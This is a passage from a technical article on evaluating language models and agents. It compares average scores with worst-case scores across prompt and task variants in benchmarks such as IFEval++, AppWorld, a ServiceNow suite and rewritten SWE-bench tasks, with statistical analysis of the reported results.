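|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 77.9% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 68.0% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.6% | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 84.9% | 47.7% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.5% | 38.0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.14 |

The ratio mostly rises with the average, as expected, but the two Qwen3.5 models are an exception. Their averages differ by less than two points, but their worst-case scores differ by twelve. A small rate of random failure could produce this difference. If Qwen3.5-27B lost 2% of its correct answers at random, for example through malformed output, its average would fall to 84.9% and its worst-case score to 48.8%, almost exactly the larger model's results. Azmi and colleagues ask for answers in a structured format and have a fallback for replies that break it, so formatting is one of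 several possible causes. Their six metrics do not include repetition consistency, which would show whether the larger model's extra failures recur.

One of their examples also shows how variants from one template can differ in difficulty. The picture shows a parabola and a line crossing it at two points, and the model has to find where the tangent to the parabola is parallel to that line. GPT-5.4 solved a version with the answer −0.40 and failed one with the answer 0.01. The benchmark accepts numerical answers within 1% of the true value, which allows an error of 0.004 in the first version but only 0.0001 in the second. A slight rounding error that is accepted in the first version could therefore make the answer wrong in the second. A worst-case score includes the strictest version of every template.

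### IFEval++ and reliable@k

IFEval++ extends IFEval, a widely used test of whether a model follows instructions about form, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Code checks only whether the reply follows these instructions, not the quality of its content. Leading models score above 90% on the original 541 prompts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added nine "cousin prompts" for each original prompt and tested 46 models.

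Their metric, *reliable@k*, gives a task 1 if the model passes all k prompts in the task's group and 0 otherwise. The mean over tasks is the worst-case score with s = k. Reliable@k is unrelated to pass@k despite the similar name. At k = 1 the only prompt is the original, so reliable@1 is the ordinary IFEval score, not an average over wordings.

A language model wrote the cousin prompts, three of each kind. The examples all come from one original prompt, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

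| Kind | Example of the change | Same request? | Same check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "a blog-style article", still at least 400 words | Yes | Yes |
| Distractor | also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | No, it asks for more | Yes |
| Reconfiguration | asks for around 450 words | No | No |

Only the rephrased prompts are equivalent variants. Reconfigured prompts are template variants when they change a number or another setting. For instructions with no setting to change, such as "answer in JSON", the writing model changed the topic or task instead and kept the check. Distractor prompts fit neither category. They ask for something extra, but the code checks only the original requirements, so a model that ignores the extra request can still pass.

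A second model, GPT-5-mini, screened every new prompt for contradictions and for mismatches with the checking code, which was included in its instructions. Dong and colleagues tested the screen on prompts with deliberate errors, and it caught 898 of 900 in the first test and 2,997 of 3,000 in the second. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Dong and colleagues also corrected faults in IFEval, including a prompt that asked for the letter "o" at least six times while the code required fewer than six.

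GPT-5 had the best result, passing all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups, so at most 117 groups (21.6%) can contain a prompt that is impossible to satisfy. The true share is probably much smaller.

### Which changes cost the most

GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% when it had to pass all ten prompts in a group. This relative loss of 18.3% was the smallest of any model, while the largest was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B. The rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th when all ten had to be passed.

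Dong and colleagues also give a score for each kind of change, based on the original prompt and three variants. Each kind has the same number of prompts, so these scores can be compared fairly, unlike those for ReCode's categories.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rephrasings | With 3 distractors | With 3 reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
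| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rephrasing lowers scores the least for all four models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it removes 3 points, while distractors and reconfigurations remove about 12 each. Distractors lower GPT-5's score more than reconfigurations do, but the reverse holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

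The kinds of variant also cause failures on largely different tasks. GPT-5 loses 5.5 points to rephrasing, 9.4 to distractors and 7.2 to reconfiguration. These losses would total 22.1 points if no task failed under more than one kind, and the actual total is 17.5. The 5.5 points are better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the 78.4%, because only rephrasing leaves the request the same.

Llama-3.3-70B scores 89.6% on the original plus one variant, whether that variant is a rephrasing or a reconfiguration. Adding two more rephrasings lowers the score by less than one point, while adding two more reconfigurations lowers it by nine. If the three reconfigured prompts were equally hard on average, the last two together could lower the score by at most twice as much as the first, or five points. The later ones are therefore probably harder, perhaps because the writing model had to move further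 from the original to produce a new version. Another possible reason comes from the pilot experiment, in which Dong and colleagues varied the requested word count in 48 prompts and found that "around" a number was much harder to satisfy than "at least" or "at most". A reconfiguration that changes one of these relations to another can therefore change the difficulty too.

The type of instruction matters even more than the kind of change. Six strong models averaged 99.1% on prompts that require a title, and they passed every prompt in 96.0% of the groups of ten. On prompts that require writing entirely in capitals, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. Dong and colleagues call the average scores standard accuracy, but some models' scores are possible only as averages over all ten prompts. One model's 82.4% on the capitals instruction, for example, cannot be a share of the 25 tasks with that instruction,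 because 82.4% of 25 is not a whole number.

### More prompts and repeated runs

In a separate test with rephrasings only, Dong and colleagues increased k beyond ten. Scores fell steadily until about k = 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored similarly at small k, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher at larger k, a difference that a benchmark with two or three wordings would have missed.

They also ran each original prompt ten times on four models, which is the control that the section on the number of variants recommends.

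| Model | Original, one run | Original, all ten runs | All ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Every model scores 12 to 18 points lower on ten different prompts than on ten runs of one prompt. The comparison probably understates the gap, because the repeated runs used a temperature of 1, while the cousin prompts used greedy decoding, which avoids chance failures. The gap does not measure sensitivity to wording, because two thirds of the new prompts change the request. Comparing ten runs of the original prompt with ten rephrasings, all at the same temperature, would isolate the effect of wording.

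Retries recover much of the loss. Dong and colleagues let a model produce several replies to each prompt and counted a group of prompts as solved if every prompt had at least one passing reply, which is the more useful of the two retry rules in the ReCode section. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B had reached with one. The gains stopped at about twelve replies. The method needs a way to pick out the passing reply, which is easy when code can check the reply, as with a word count, and much harder when the quality of the content matters.

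Training on further cousin prompts made from the same 541 originals also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score, from 34.8% to above 45%, while training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. Dong and colleagues removed exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, but the training and test prompts still came from the same originals and were altered in the same ways. As with ReCode's dead code, the gain may not extend to tasks or changes that the training did not include.

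## Agent tasks made from templates: AppWorld and ServiceNow

Template variants also work for testing agents that operate software. Each variant is the same kind of job with different people, goods or records, and a program checks the result. AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, has three variants of each job, and a 2026 benchmark from the software company ServiceNow has ten.

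### How AppWorld builds and checks a job

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including versions of Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test teams of small models, AppWorld has 457 functions that a program can call and 101 database tables, with data on about 100 fictional people. The agent receives an instruction from one of these people and carries it out by writing Python code that calls the functions.

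AppWorld calls a template a *scenario*. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi et al., 2026) gives the example "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". A three-part program turns this into variants. The first part picks the user, fills in the color and size, and adapts a copy of the standard database. The second compares the database before and after the agent's work, and checks that every expected change happened and no other did. The third is a reference solution, which shows that the variant is solvable.

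Suppose the three variants ask for a red shirt in medium, a blue one in large and a green one in small. The check requires one new order for the right shirt from the right user. An agent that places this order but also deletes something from the user's cart fails. If the green shirt is on the second page of search results, an agent that reads only the first page passes the first two variants and fails the third, although the instructions differ only in color and size.

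AppWorld reports two scores. *Task Goal Completion* (TGC) is the share of all variants that the agent solves, which is the average score. *Scenario Goal Completion* (SGC) is the share of scenarios in which the agent solves all three variants, which is the worst-case score for s = 3. The shirt scenario adds two successes out of three to TGC and nothing to SGC.

The normal test set has 56 scenarios (168 variants), and the challenge test set has 139 (417 variants). The challenge set requires longer sequences of actions and can involve applications that do not occur in the training tasks (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *HyperAgent*).

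### Between the cube and the task score

If every variant had the same success rate M and all outcomes were independent, SGC would be M³ on average. If the agent always solved either all three variants of a scenario or none, SGC would equal M. The position of the actual score W between these two values is

(W − M³) / (M − M³)

This position is 0 when the scenario score equals the cube of the task score, and 1 when it equals the task score. We would expect a position of 0.4 if the tasks in 40% of scenarios either all passed or all failed, and outcomes in the other scenarios were independent, with the same average task score in both groups.

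The pairs of scores in the table come from several papers. The early GPT-4o scores, now only of historical interest, are from Zhai and colleagues. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores for Qwen2.5-32B after training with LOOP, a reinforcement-learning method. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, and a Qwen3-14B agent that Alibaba Cloud trained and submitted to the AppWorld leaderboard. The DeepSeek Flash scores are from *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the GPT-5.5 scores, which cover 34 of the challenge scenarios, are from Chen and colleagues.

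| Agent | Test set | TGC | Cube of TGC | SGC | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | normal | 48.8% | 11.6% | 32.1% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | challenge | 30.2% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with LOOP (2025) | normal | 71.3% | 36.2% | 53.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with LOOP (2025) | challenge | 45.7% | 9.5% | 26.6% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | normal | 61.9% | 23.7% | 46.4% | 0.59 |
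| GPT-5.1 | challenge | 52.5% | 14.5% | 30.9% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | normal | 69.1% | 33.0% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | challenge | 47.0% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | normal | 86.9% | 65.6% | 80.4% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | challenge | 67.6% | 30.9% | 50.4% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek Flash | normal | 85.7% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | challenge | 64.7% | 27.1% | 51.1% | 0.64 |
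| GPT-5.5 | 34 challenge scenarios | 85.3% | 62.1% | 70.6% | 0.37 |

Every scenario score is above the cube of the task score, so variants of the same scenario tend to pass or fail together. This tendency is stronger in some agents than in others. On the normal set, Qwen3-14B failed 22 variants across 11 scenarios, and DeepSeek Flash failed 24 across 17. Their scenario scores therefore differ by almost 11 points, while their task scores differ by about one. If DeepSeek Flash's 24 failures had fallen at random, they would have affected about 21 scenarios.

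On the challenge set, DeepSeek Flash's failures are much more concentrated. It failed 147 variants in 68 scenarios, while the same number of failures spread at random would have affected about 101 scenarios. Qwen3-14B solved 12 more variants than DeepSeek Flash on this set but completed one fewer scenario.

One source of correlation is that some jobs are much longer than others. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in 206 AppWorld scenarios, the first variant of each took between 7 and 649 function calls, with a median of 27. An agent will often solve all three variants of a short job and none of a very long one. This raises the scenario score above the cube of the task score even if the agent's behavior within each scenario is erratic.

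AppWorld's difficulty labels give a rough idea of how much this matters. On the normal set, DeepSeek-V3 solved 89.5% of variants at level 1, 75.0% at level 2 and 46.0% at level 3. If all variants at a level were equally hard and their outcomes were independent, its scenario score would be about 40%. Its actual scenario score is 48%, while the cube of its overall task score is 33%, so the three levels explain a little under half of that gap. The rest presumably comes from finer differences between scenarios, such as which applications they involve.

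SGC can also fall below the cube of TGC. If an agent always solved two variants of each scenario and never solved the third, TGC would be 67% and its cube 30%, but SGC would be zero. An SGC near the cube therefore does not rule out large, systematic differences in difficulty between variants.

Ning and colleagues resample whole scenarios when they calculate confidence intervals, to account for correlation within scenarios. The scenario score moves in large steps, since one scenario is worth 1.8 points on the normal set and 2.9 points in the GPT-5.5 test.

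The abbreviation SGC may also mean different things in different papers. *Not All Skills Help* expands it as "Sub-Goal Completion" and describes a score with partial credit. But its values for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, such as 26 and 27 out of 56, and fit AppWorld's definition. For GPT-5.4 on the normal set, it reports an SGC of 91.9% and a TGC of 82.1%. A scenario score cannot exceed the task score, so this SGC must be a different measure. Based on its TGC alone, GPT-5.4's scenario score could be between 46% and 82%.

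### Equal scenario scores, different task scores

AppWorld-UL, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, changes AppWorld tasks so that the agent has to talk to the user. In one group of 34 scenarios, the instruction leaves out a detail the agent must ask about, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. An agent passes a variant only if it asks the necessary questions and completes the task.

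| Agent | Variants solved (of 102) | Scenarios completed (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 34 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% more variants than Qwen 3.7 Max, but both completed the same number of scenarios, meaning they solved all three variants. Of Qwen 3.7 Max's 34 successes, 24 were in complete scenarios, and it rarely asked and finished the job in exactly two of the three variants. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 26 successes but completed no scenarios. If its successes were scattered at random, we would expect between zero and one complete scenario, so this result needs no special explanation.

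The sampling settings may partly explain the difference between the first two models. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 at a temperature of 1 and Qwen 3.7 Max at 0, and higher temperatures usually produce more random failures.

Training can also increase the share of successes that fall in complete scenarios. In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to consult a library of advice that another model, Qwen3-Max, wrote and revised from records of the agent's attempts. On the normal set, the resulting agent solved 40 variants and completed 8 scenarios, while the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 30 variants and completed 2. The SkillForge agent had 16 successes outside complete scenarios, compared with 24 for the baseline. Variants of one scenario would often need the same advice, which may be why more of them succeeded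 together, but the counts are small.

### Reliable Task Goal Completion

Gupta and colleagues measured consistency across repeated runs separately from consistency across variants. Their *Reliable Task Goal Completion* (RTGC) is the share of individual variants that the agent solves in all of several runs, so it is a form of pass^k. They tested a GPT-4o agent on the normal set with different worked examples in its prompt.

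| Worked examples in the prompt | TGC | RTGC | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% |
| One, the same for every task | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% |
| One, from the most similar solved task | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% |
| Two, chosen together to cover the task's steps | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

The figures fit two runs per variant. For example, 15.2% of 56 scenarios is 8.5, which makes sense only as an average of two runs.

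Gupta and colleagues interpret RTGC as reliability across runs and SGC as robustness across variants. But SGC also falls when an agent fails by chance, and RTGC can be used to estimate by how much. The estimate assumes that the three variants of each scenario are equally hard and that variants with unreliable results succeed about half the time. For such a variant, requiring two successes, as RTGC does, lowers the success rate from 50% to 25%, and requiring three, as SGC does, lowers it to 12.5%. These are drops of 25 and 37.5 points, so chance should put SGC below TGC by about one and a half times the gap between TGC and RTGC.

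For the agent without examples, this estimate is 19.7 points, and SGC is 19.9 points below TGC. Randomness could explain the whole gap, so the low SGC isn't evidence that some variants were harder than others. With one similar example, the estimate is 10.4 points and the actual gap is 19.4. The extra 9 points, or about five scenarios, suggest that some variants were harder for the agent than others. With two examples chosen together, the estimate is 6.8 points and the actual gap is 12.2.

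This calculation depends on how often unreliable variants are assumed to succeed. If they succeed much more than half the time, the loss from chance could be up to twice the gap between TGC and RTGC. For the agent with two examples, that would be 9 of the 12.2 points, and the rest would amount to less than two scenarios.

### Ten instances of each ServiceNow task

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on business software, including ServiceNow's platform for managing IT support. The ServiceNow part has 33 task types, such as ordering equipment from a catalog, creating an incident record or sorting a list. Each type has ten *seeds*, which are template variants with different records, filters and field values.

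The main purpose was to compare three ways of operating the platform. A *terminal agent* writes commands that call the platform's programming interface directly. A *web agent* clicks and types in a browser. A *tool-use agent* can only call functions from a fixed catalog of 83.

Bechard and colleagues ran each agent once per seed and calculated the chance that it succeeds on all k seeds drawn from the same task type. They used the formula and name of pass^k, but each attempt is at a different variant, so the result is a worst-case score. At k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate, and at k = 10 it is the share of task types on which the agent succeeded on every seed.

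| Model | Interface | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | terminal | 78.7% | 59.6% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | web | 77.9% | 60.9% | 53.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | terminal | 73.3% | 43.9% | 27.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | web | 72.7% | 44.5% | 30.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | terminal | 77.0% | 65.5% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | web | 69.4% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 15.2% |
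| Gemini 3.1 Pro | terminal | 78.5% | 57.9% | 46.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | web | 62.1% | 31.4% | 20.5% | 12.1% |

With a terminal, Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 78.7% and Sonnet 4.6 has one of 73.3%, a gap of about 5 points (k = 1). Opus 4.6 succeeds on all ten seeds for 40.6% of task types, but Sonnet 4.6 does so for only 9.1%, a gap of more than 31 points (k = 10).

The difference comes mainly from how the failures are spread across types. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on every seed for 3 of the 33 types and failed every seed for one. On the other 29, it averaged about 7 successes out of 10. If all types had been equally hard, its score at k = 10 would have been 4.5%, not far below the actual 9.1%. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 9.1%, far below the actual 40.6%, because its failures were concentrated in fewer types.

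ServiceNow's scores at k = 3 can be compared with AppWorld's, since both require three successes. On a scale from 0 (the cube of the success rate) to 1 (the success rate itself), the scores fall at 0.13 for Sonnet 4.6 with a terminal, 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.36 for Opus 4.6 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4. Only Sonnet 4.6 is outside the range in the AppWorld table. Comparing AppWorld's three-variant scores with ServiceNow's at k = 10 would be misleading, because scores drop as more successes are required. If GPT-5.5's success rates on AppWorld followed a Beta distribution, its score of 70.6% would fall to about 52% with ten variants per scenario.

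### Interfaces that separate at k = 10

For both Claude models, the terminal and web agents score within a point of each other at k = 1. At k = 10, the web agent leads by 7.8 points with Opus 4.6 and by 6.5 points with Sonnet 4.6, a gap that an average score would not show. But the gap amounts to only two task types for each model, and scores on about 33 types have standard errors of 5 to 9 points, so this is weak evidence that browsers make these models more consistent.

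For GPT-5.4, the terminal agent handles all ten seeds of 15 task types, compared with 5 for the web agent. The difference is much larger, but the terminal agent was already 7.6 points ahead at k = 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's terminal agent leads by 16 points at k = 1 and 21 at k = 10. Since the direction of the difference depends on the model, Bechard and colleagues do not claim that either interface is more consistent.

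The tool-use agents score zero at k = 10 with all four models, although they succeed at least once on between 33% and 55% of task types. Their catalog has no suitable function for 21 of the 33 types, so they would fail on most types even if they chose functions perfectly. In practice, the terminal agents cannot solve one type, which asks them to act as another user. This depends on information stored in a browser session, which none of them found a way to reproduce. A worst-case score does not distinguish such a missing capability from an occasional mistake.

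Scores also vary by the kind of operation. Across the four models, the terminal agents succeed on all ten seeds (k = 10) for 69.4% of catalog request types and 55.0% of types that create a record, while their single-seed success rates are 96.1% and 89.0%. A constant success rate of 96.1% would give 67% at k = 10, so a small, evenly spread failure rate is enough to explain the catalog result. The score at k = 10 is zero in every category where the agent must read or calculate a displayed value.

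### What a failed variant means

Neither benchmark measures sensitivity to wording. AppWorld keeps the instruction's wording fixed apart from the inserted details, while the user and the starting database can change. ServiceNow's seeds also keep the operation fixed, and Bechard and colleagues rewrote vague instructions to be precise, for instance changing "sort the list by priority" to "sort the incident list by priority". If an agent passes nine seeds and fails the tenth, the likely cause is chance or something in the tenth seed's data.

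Bechard and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on all 330 ServiceNow tasks with each interface, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between seeds is chance. The standard deviation of its success rate was between 0.5 and 1.4 points. Even at 1.4 points, two runs of the same seed would have different outcomes only about 13% of the time, if tasks vary independently. Judging by the terminal agent's scores at k = 1 and k = 3, two different seeds of one task type have different outcomes at least 21% of the time. Some seeds therefore seem harder for that agent than others, though a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise.

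A harder seed may expose a fault in the agent. The agent in the shirt example reads only one page of results in every variant, but it fails only when the shirt is on a later page. Such shortcuts are common enough that *Not All Skills Help* gives its AppWorld agents a standing instruction to read every page of any list. Requiring success on all three variants catches this kind of shortcut if at least one variant puts the needed item on a later page. Rewording the task without changing the database would not catch it.

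Other failures are less informative about the agent. When a ServiceNow task asks for a figure from a dashboard chart, the terminal agent usually recalculates it from the underlying tables. Depending on the numbers in that seed, rounding or formatting can make the result differ from the displayed figure. An agent could therefore use the same method on all ten seeds and fail only one. The same difficulty arises with DynaMath's regenerated problems.

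AppWorld also checks results more strictly than ServiceNow. It fails an agent that makes any unrequested change, while ServiceNow's checks only confirm that the requested result exists. In one ServiceNow run, an agent passed after creating two problem records when the task asked for one. Bechard and colleagues found such cases to be rare, but stricter checks could noticeably lower scores at k = 10. If an extra check failed 1% of successful attempts at random, it would lower the success rate by less than one point but remove almost 10% of the task types that pass on all ten seeds.

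A company that wants to automate a recurring job may care less about why the automation fails than about how often. Bechard and colleagues argue that an automation that works four times in five still needs supervision. Their score at k = 10 is more relevant to such a company than the average, provided the seeds resemble its own records.

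## Agent studies that average over variants instead

Most studies that give agents several variants of each task average the outcomes rather than requiring success on every variant. They compare this average with the agent's success rate on the original task to measure how much the rate drops when the form of the task changes. Averaging is attractive in agent studies because a single attempt can take dozens of steps, which limits researchers to a few attempts per task.

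### Rewriting the code around a bug

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta et al., 2026) tests whether agents that repair software still succeed when the surrounding code looks different. It uses 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real problem reports in software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a problem report, and it succeeds if its edits make the tests that failed because of the problem pass without breaking the tests that already passed. Claude Opus 4.5 had previously solved every selected task in its original form.

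The researchers wrote 14 transformations that change the code but preserve its behavior. Several resemble ReCode's, such as inserting dead code or renaming variables. Others wrap a block in a condition that is always true, or split a string into two joined parts. Two add decoys, unused methods or strings that contain a word from the problem report and turn up when the agent searches for it.

A program builds each variant by choosing three of the 14 transformations at random and applying them to the files that the reference solution edits, plus other files chosen at random. Within a file, it rewrites 70% of the places where a transformation fits. The changes target a median of about 7% of a project's lines. The program does not search for variants that make a particular agent fail, so Mahmud and colleagues describe the measured losses as lower bounds on what a deliberate search could cause.

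The study covered four models, each with two *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. One scaffold, mini-SWE agent, offers only a command line. The other, OpenCode, has many tools and can pass work to subagents. Running each combination on two benchmarks gave 16 configurations. In each, the agent attempted every original task 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for a total of 17,280 runs across all configurations.

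| Scaffold and benchmark | Success on original code | Mean drop on variants |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The figures in the table are averages over the four models. Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 6 of them. If the rewrites had no effect, we would expect about one such interval by chance. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

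Mahmud and colleagues found that no model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and benchmark.

Part of this unevenness is probably noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of an agent's score across complete passes was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Each configuration on Verified in *A Jagged Frontier* has 560 original runs and 560 variant runs, each set about the size of one such pass, so a measured drop should have a standard error of roughly 1 to 2.5 points. The two results for MiniMax could easily differ by chance, but the gap between Qwen's results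 is harder to explain that way.

### A few tasks account for most of the loss

Three of the 26 tasks account for 4.8 points of the 6.7-point average drop. Opus 4.5's success rate fell by 50, 40 and 35 points on these three tasks, and by an average of about 2 points on the other 23.

Mahmud and colleagues' confidence intervals treat the tasks as fixed and cover only the randomness of the runs and variants, so they don't show how far the result extends beyond the tasks tested. If we treat the 26 tasks as a sample from a larger population, the three large drops alone imply a standard error of at least 2.6 points. A sample without tasks like these might have shown a drop of only 2 points.

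With 20 runs on each side, the interval for an individual task excludes zero only if success changes by about 25 points or more. That happened in 14 of the 432 combinations of a task and a configuration, which is no more than chance could produce. But the direction of the changes shows that the rewrites had some effect overall. On Verified, success fell in 65 combinations and rose in 35, and on Pro it fell in 79 and rose in 44. If the rewrites had no effect, a split as uneven as either would happen less than once in 200 experiments.

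The researchers also read 20 transcripts to see how the rewrites interfered. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the problem report and found several of the planted strings, which distracted it from the relevant code. In another, Kimi K2.5 attributed a test failure to a piece of text that a transformation had split, and submitted its faulty repair. Opus 4.5 also sometimes tidied up the rewritten code, and these extra changes could break something.

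Some agents undid the rewrites. MiniMax M2.5 found in one project's history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its repair. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys because agents often restored the original code when there were too many. Such runs make the average drop smaller because the agent is back on the original task.

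### Successful runs that cost more

The rewrites raised the cost of runs more consistently than they lowered success. Mahmud and colleagues compared only successful runs so long failed attempts could not distort the result. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of the text the model read and wrote rose by 4.0% to 22.9% across all eight configurations. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

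The number of steps rose less, by at most 9.9%, because the agents also processed more text per step. Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on Verified took about 20% fewer steps on the variants but wrote more than twice as much per step. Its cost per step rose by 30% and its total cost by 4%. Neither an average success rate nor a worst-case score reflects this effect, because the agent still passes.

### Why each variant gets one run

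Mahmud and colleagues run each variant once instead of running fewer variants several times each. They prove that this gives the most precise average for a fixed total number of runs.

Suppose the agent's success rate differs between variants of a task with variance σ². Let ν be the average variance within a variant, which comes from randomness between runs. With N variants and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

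σ²/N + ν/(NK)

For a fixed total of R = NK runs, this equals (Kσ² + ν)/R. Only the first term in the numerator grows with K, so K = 1 is best whenever the variants differ at all. Another run on an old variant provides new information only about the agent's randomness, while a run on a new variant also provides information about how much the variants differ.

For example, suppose the agent always succeeds on half of a task's variants and 60% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 80%, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.12. With 20 runs, the standard errors are as follows.

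| Allocation of 20 runs | Variance between variants | Variance between runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, 1 run each | 0.002 | 0.006 | 8.9 points |
| 5 variants, 4 runs each | 0.008 | 0.006 | 11.8 points |
| 1 variant, 20 runs | 0.040 | 0.006 | 21.4 points |

The estimate is unbiased in all three designs. A single run measures its variant's success rate imprecisely, but its expected value equals that rate, so the errors average out across variants.

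The proof applies only to the average. As the section on the number of variants explains, single runs mix the two sources of variation, so this design cannot measure σ² from the variant runs alone. Mahmud and colleagues call σ² a measure of consistency but do not estimate it. Estimating it would require at least two runs on some variants, which would make the average less precise for the same total number of runs.

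### What an all-20 rule would have given

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every variant passes all 20 variants of a task only 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. It would pass all of 20 runs on the original code just as rarely. If the researchers had published this 36% as a worst-case score next to an ordinary success rate of 95%, the rewrites would have appeared to cause a large drop in performance even though they had no effect.

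The rule also changes which losses matter, as three invented cases show.

| Success rate, original to variants | Loss in average | All 20 pass, original | All 20 pass, variants | Loss in all-20 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 98% | 2 points | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| 95% to 93% | 2 points | 36% | 23% | 12 points |
| 80% to 60% | 20 points | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

An all-20 score can drop sharply when an agent does slightly worse on tasks it almost always solves, but it barely changes when the agent does much worse on tasks it solves less reliably. The three tasks behind the 6.7-point drop would all have failed the all-20 rule on the variants. Each would have lowered the all-20 score by 3.8 points if Opus 4.5 had passed all 20 original runs of that task, and would not have changed it otherwise.

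Mahmud and colleagues' counts of rises and falls set upper limits on the all-20 scores. If success on a task was lower on the variants than on the original, the agent must have failed at least one variant. So 65 of the 224 combinations on Verified and 79 of the 208 on Pro cannot count toward the all-20 score. Averaged over configurations, that score is therefore at most 71% on Verified and 62% on Pro, compared with average success rates on the variants of about 84% and 75%.

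The same reasoning applies to the original code. If success was higher on the variants, the agent must have failed at least one original run, so it could have passed all 20 in at most 84% of combinations on Verified and 79% on Pro. Because these are only upper limits, the difference between them does not measure the effect of the rewrites.

The counts limit that effect only very loosely. A combination with the same success rate in both conditions passes the all-20 rule in both or in neither, so any difference between the two all-20 scores must come from combinations whose success rates changed. On Verified, the rewrites could have lowered the all-20 score by up to 29 points or raised it by up to 16. On Pro, they could have lowered it by up to 38 points or raised it by up to 21. Calculating the exact effect requires only the number of passes on each task in each condition.

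An all-20 rule would have been much better at exposing a single harmful transformation. The program picks three of 14 transformations for each variant, so each one appears in about 21% of variants. Suppose one of them always made an agent fail a task it otherwise always solved. The agent's average on that task would fall by about 21 points, too little in most cases for the task's confidence interval to exclude zero. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 variants contains the transformation, so the task would almost certainly fail the all-20 rule.

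### Repeating the original as often as there are variants

To fix the 95% problem, evaluators can use the control from the section on the number of variants. They run each original task as many times as it has variants, then compare the share of tasks passed on every run of the original with the share passed on every variant.

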